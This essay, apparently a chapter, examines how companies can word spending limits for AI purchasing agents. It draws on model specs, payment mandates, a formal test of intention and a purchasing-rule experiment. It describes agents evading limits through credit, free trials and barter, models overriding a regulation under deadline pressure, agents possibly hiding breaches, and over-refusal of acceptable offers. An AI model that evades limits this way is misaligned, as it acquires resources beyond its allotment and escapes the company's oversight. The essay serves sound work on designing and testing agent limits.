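| Another firm's agent does the remaining work as a favour | Allowed | Forbidden | Refuse or ask |
| A seller replaces a faulty $20 file free of charge | Allowed | Unclear | Accept |
| A public website shows prices without registration | Allowed | Unclear | Accept |

The company's reasons for the limit allow the replacement file, because it creates no debt, no new dealings and no new access. Someone who read the limit strictly might refuse the file, since the agent would have received $120 worth of goods. The same reasons allow the public website. An agent that knew only the dollar limit would have to guess whether either was allowed.

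An agent could also use the reasons for a limit as an excuse to get around it. It might argue that a thirty-day invoice does no harm if it reports the debt at once. The company could add that its reasons help decide what counts towards the $100 but never justify going over it. Tax anti-avoidance rules work in a similar way, since they cancel tax advantages without creating any.

Stating the purpose of a limit can take fewer words than listing what it forbids. The Codex user's brief banned the ChatGPT website but not metered billing. It could have said that the job must cost nothing beyond the subscription. Whether the agent would have obeyed depends partly on how its developer trained it to read instructions.

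### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. It also tells them not to pursue a user's goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if someone is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not contact the colleague itself.

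One section forbids models from adopting goals of their own, including "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". Models may consider such goals only where doing so is strictly instrumental to following their instructions. This rules out an agent that collects computing power for its own sake, but it does little about the agent with the database, which would seek computing power only to finish its assigned job. Credit, paid work and free trials could all be instrumental to that job.

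Before a model acts on its own, OpenAI wants it and the user to agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, how much money and time it may use, and when it must stop for approval. The model must keep to that scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish within the scope, it should report this and ask for more. OpenAI lists acquiring resources and creating further agents as high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation, and any agent that takes over part of the work must keep to the same scope.

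OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a latest time, a maximum cost and additional details. The company could enter $100 as the maximum cost, but "maximum cost" could refer to any of the totals in the earlier ledger, from $95 to $425. The instruction to buy data also authorises the agent to acquire some resources, and the agent may read it as covering data bought on credit. The company could use the field for additional details to explain what counts towards the $100 and why.

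OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the document now has five values, founded on faithfulness to human intent, which doesn't mean literal obedience. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts and found an added note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This is close to an instruction not to look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

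The revision also moved the rules on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to a level that users can override explicitly. A company can therefore permit more side effects, but with a careless instruction it might permit more than it intended.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new version's examples about money. In one, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London, and must not exceed either. In another, a user wants a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means available, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

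The second example is less helpful for spending limits than it looks, because the workaround involves a lie, which the model would have to refuse under any budget. An honest free trial would be a harder case. Thezvi similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do when the choice is difficult.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules and tries to explain the rules it does include. It argues that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, but often fail to cover unforeseen situations. It considers them most useful where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. On resources, Anthropic tells Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised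 ways. As with OpenAI's scope, the principal still has to make clear what it has authorised.

By Anthropic's criteria, the company might keep a firm ban on loans in its name, since a loan could ruin it, and rely on a stated purpose to cover free plans and favours. Anthropic also believes that a few well-understood rules, combined with good judgment, generalise better than constraints imposed without explanation. If that is right, the sentence about debts, strangers and access would help even an agent that already had a complete list of bans.

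OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for not relying on a short statement of purpose. A model often lacks information about the user's situation, and detailed rules reduce variation between similar cases and give people something definite to criticise and test. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the difficult decisions. But OpenAI accepts that explicit rules can't cover everything, and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions such as respecting the agreed scope and avoiding bad surprises.

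Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published specifications, using other models as judges, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. A company should treat these documents as a guide to developers' aims and test the agent it uses.

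### Limits that a seller can check

When an agent buys something from another firm, the seller doesn't normally see the principal's instructions. Luitel (2026), in the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The instruction not to buy stays within the company that runs the agent, so the retailer sees only a valid access token, perhaps one that the user approved weeks earlier, and fills the order.

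Luitel proposes that this company keep the original request and translate it into limits that other firms can enforce. For the shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves the translation before the agent starts. The retailer checks the limits at checkout, and every firm involved records the same reference number for the task. If the translation is wrong, investigators can compare it with the original request.

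Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorised in a digitally signed mandate. In the version Google first released in 2025, an intent mandate covered purchases that an agent could complete while the user was away. It contained a description in ordinary language and conditions that a program could check, such as permitted sellers and an expiry time. Luitel notes that AP2 can show which limits the user approved but doesn't determine who bears a loss.

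The purpose version of the $100 limit is hard to translate into conditions that sellers can check. A seller can check that an order costs less than $20, that the buyer is paying in advance and that the mandate hasn't expired. It can't check that the agent has obtained no more than $100 worth of resources by any route, because it doesn't know what the agent got elsewhere. A host offering a free trial has no payment to authorise and may never ask for a mandate. The conditions that sellers can enforce therefore closely resemble the list of bans, and the purpose remains in the ordinary-language description, which the agent can read beforehand and an investigator can read afterwards.

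The company's own purchasing program is better placed because it can keep a running total across sellers. It could also send each proposed deal and the purpose to a second model, and hold any deal that model flags as a breach. On its own, the program would let the barter through because the price is zero, but a second model might flag the sales figures. The second model can review only the deals that reach it, so the agent must still be unable to bypass the purchasing program.

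### Finding out why the agent acted

A company that finds that its agent has opened a free hosting account may want to know whether it did so to get more resources. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal test for questions like this. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would not have needed to act if the outcome had been guaranteed without its action.

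More precisely, let π be what the agent did, let U be its score, and let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if some alternative π′ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π]

and no smaller part of Y would be enough. The left side is the score the agent expected from what it did. The right side is the score it could have expected from doing something else, with the outcomes in Y assured.

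Suppose, as before, that the agent scores a finished database at 100 and an unfinished one at 40. Opening a free account gives it the computing power it needs to finish, but it subtracts 3 points for the trouble, so it expects 97. If the company had guaranteed the same computing power, the agent could have skipped the account and scored 100. Because it would have scored higher without the account in that case, we can infer that it opened the account to get the computing power.

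Now suppose the agent already has enough computing power, but the company has asked it to publish the database with this host. The job scores 40 until it does. New customers automatically receive free computing credit. The agent again expects a score of 97 from opening the account. If it had the credit but didn't open the account, it would score only 40, so the credit is a side effect.

Both agents now hold the same account and the same credit, so the company can't tell them apart by counting resources. But they will react differently to a patch. If the company bans free trials, the agent that lacks computing power still has a reason to look for it elsewhere, while the other only needs somewhere to publish. The test helps the company predict which agent will try another route.

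A company that tests one benefit at a time could miss an intention when the agent has a second motive. Suppose the account also provides a backup worth 5 points to the agent that lacks computing power, so opening it now scores 102. If computing power is guaranteed, skipping the account scores 100. The agent would still open it, so a test of computing power alone would miss its intention to get computing power. If the backup is guaranteed as well, skipping the account scores 105, and the agent would skip it. Under the full definition, the agent intended to get both, because both have to be in Y before it would skip the account.

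The company can't look up an agent's scores, but it can repeat the job with a larger budget, as in the earlier tests, and see whether the agent still opens the account. Ward and colleagues also showed how to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. In a real incident, however, the company usually sees only what the agent did, not what it would have done with a larger budget.

### Learning the purpose from patches

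Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could work out the purpose of a limit from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a blue vase after its owners ban breaking white ones. If the robot treated each ban as an example of a general behaviour its owners want to prevent, it would probably conclude that it shouldn't break any vases.

Even the rule about white vases requires some generalising, because it has to apply in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied patches, an agent could deduce most of the other patches its owners would want.

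A calculation shows why the patches need to be varied. Suppose there are ten routes to extra resources, three of which involve debt. The agent initially thinks it equally likely that the company objects only to debt or to all ten routes. It assumes that each patch bans a route picked at random from those the company objects to. The company bans credit and then loans. If it objects only to debt, the chance of these two patches in this order is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If it objects to everything, the chance is 1/10 × 1/9, or 1/90. The agent should now favor the debt-only explanation by 15 to 1. A single patch against paid work would rule out the debt-only explanation.

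A company that bans each route after its agent uses it may well produce such a misleading series, since similar routes tend to come up one after another. The company could include a few bans on routes the agent has never tried and a few examples of what it allows, such as reading public websites.

The company wrote each patch after noticing what the agent had done, so the agent could also draw a more worrying conclusion, that it must not let the company notice. Armstrong similarly asked whether an agent could learn from patches without learning to manipulate people, and pointed out that the simplest explanation is sometimes wrong. The company can provide evidence against the worrying conclusion by approving some of the deals it notices, and by not punishing the agent when the agent reports a breach itself.

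A company that states its purpose directly avoids this guesswork, but a simple phrase can hide a complicated boundary. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) makes this objection to AI designs in general. An AI that learned to value smiles from pictures of smiling people might fill space with molecular smiley faces, because nothing in the pictures ruled them out. People find the category easy only because they share a lot of unstated knowledge about what matters. "Resources" could be a similar category, since it might or might not include a discount, a colleague's advice or a faster way of sorting the data.

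"More resources than allotted" is a much simpler concept than "low value". To avoid every outcome of low value, an agent would have to understand everything its principal cares about, including whether the database is any good, whereas to keep to its allotment it mainly has to know what it received, from whom, and whether it now owes anything or has new access. Bookkeepers answer similar questions about records and contracts every day. If a case is doubtful, the agent can ask about it or refuse it, and will usually lose no more than some time or part of a database.

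That reply is weaker for an agent that looks for exceptions, as tax advisers do. A purpose works best when the agent applies it in good faith.

### How much the wording matters

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how the wording of a rule affects purchases. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated Slack workspace and chose a supplier for toner cartridges. A regulation applied to purchases over $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two. Each model answered each version of the request 25 times.

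In one wording, the researchers commanded the assistant to use certified suppliers, and in another they stated neutrally that the state had enacted a regulation. In some versions, they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Command | Command with small fine | Neutral statement |
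|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |
| Average of all twelve | 98% | 84% | 70% |

The command worked almost perfectly when nothing else interfered. The neutral statement did worse, though part of the difference may come from missing information. The neutral sentence, as quoted in the paper's main text, mentions a regulation but not certificates, so a model had to make the connection itself. A company that wants its agent to treat a purpose as binding should state the purpose as an instruction and explain what it requires.

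Mentioning a small fine made some models less obedient. The certified toner cost $2,400 more, so an agent that treats the fine as a price should risk it unless an audit is certain. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance. Similarly, if the company explains that each unapproved invoice costs it $15 in staff time, its agent may conclude that a $30 saving justifies an unapproved invoice. It would be safer to explain the kind of harm and leave out the dollar amount.

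Pressure had a larger effect than wording. When the prompt combined the neutral statement with the small fine and an employee mentioned a deadline, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. The researchers then added a broad instruction, closer to a purpose than to a named ban, telling the models to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asks. Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered to 100%, but no other model got above 45%, and the average for all twelve was about 25%.

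Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found that telling an agent its success was critical made little difference, while blocking the approved path made a large difference. The two results may be compatible. Certified suppliers needed at least a week to deliver, so a deadline could make the permitted choice useless as well as expensive. For the agent with the database, the equivalent would be a job it can't finish on time within its $100. The company should include such a job in its tests.

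The broad instruction did help against other kinds of pressure. Averaged over nine tactics and the two weakest levels of enforcement, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's rate of obeying the rule by 76 percentage points, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. So a company can't assume that a stated purpose that works with one model will work with another. Okamoto and colleagues also found that neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey.

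In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, often as something to override. These models had seen the rule and found a reason to set it aside, and a limit defined by its purpose leaves more room for such reasons than a ban does. When a user simply asked the assistant to double-check, it often corrected a violation and usually kept a compliant choice. The company's purchasing program could send the same request before every order at almost no cost.

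These results come from a single choice among listed suppliers. None of the suppliers offered a way around the rule, and no condition explained what the regulation was for. The experiment therefore shows how wording and pressure affect obedience to a purchasing rule, but it doesn't measure whether stating a rule's purpose stops an agent from finding a way around it.

### When the agent gets the purpose wrong

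An agent that goes over $100 may have misunderstood the limit, for example by thinking that only money counts or that each supplier has its own $100. To check, the company could quiz the agent before the job on whether it would accept, refuse or ask about each of 20 invented offers. If the agent refuses the barter in the quiz but accepts it during the job, it probably didn't misunderstand the limit. The company should run the quiz in a separate session, since the questions might otherwise remind the agent of the limit and improve its behavior during the job.

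An agent can also be too cautious. Suppose it gets 200 offers in a month, of which 10 would break the limit, and it misjudges 5% of each kind. On average it refuses 9.5 of the 10 bad offers, but also 9.5 of the 190 acceptable ones, so half of its refusals are mistakes. If it asked the company about every offer, somebody would have to answer 200 questions. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The company could reduce the number of questions by listing common cases the limit doesn't cover, such as public web pages and replacements for faulty goods.

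An agent's good intentions are hard to verify. OpenAI's account of the *Model Spec* explains that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An agent that stops at $100 may have understood the purpose of the limit, or it may have learned only that testers want it to stop. Its explanation of its own behaviour isn't enough to tell which. In the toner experiment, 4% of violations came with reasoning that never mentioned the regulation, and two of the four most obedient models had the highest rates of such violations. The company has to check what the agent obtained, whichever wording of the limit the company uses.

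The company can compare the wordings in the simulation with six routes. One group of runs would have only the $100 figure, another the list of bans, a third the purpose, and a fourth both the list and the purpose. Each group would face the same deadline and at least one route that the list doesn't name. If the agent switches routes in 30% of runs with the list and 10% with the purpose, the company needs about 62 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should also count the acceptable offers that the agent refuses, since an agent could stay within the limit by refusing every offer and never finish the database.
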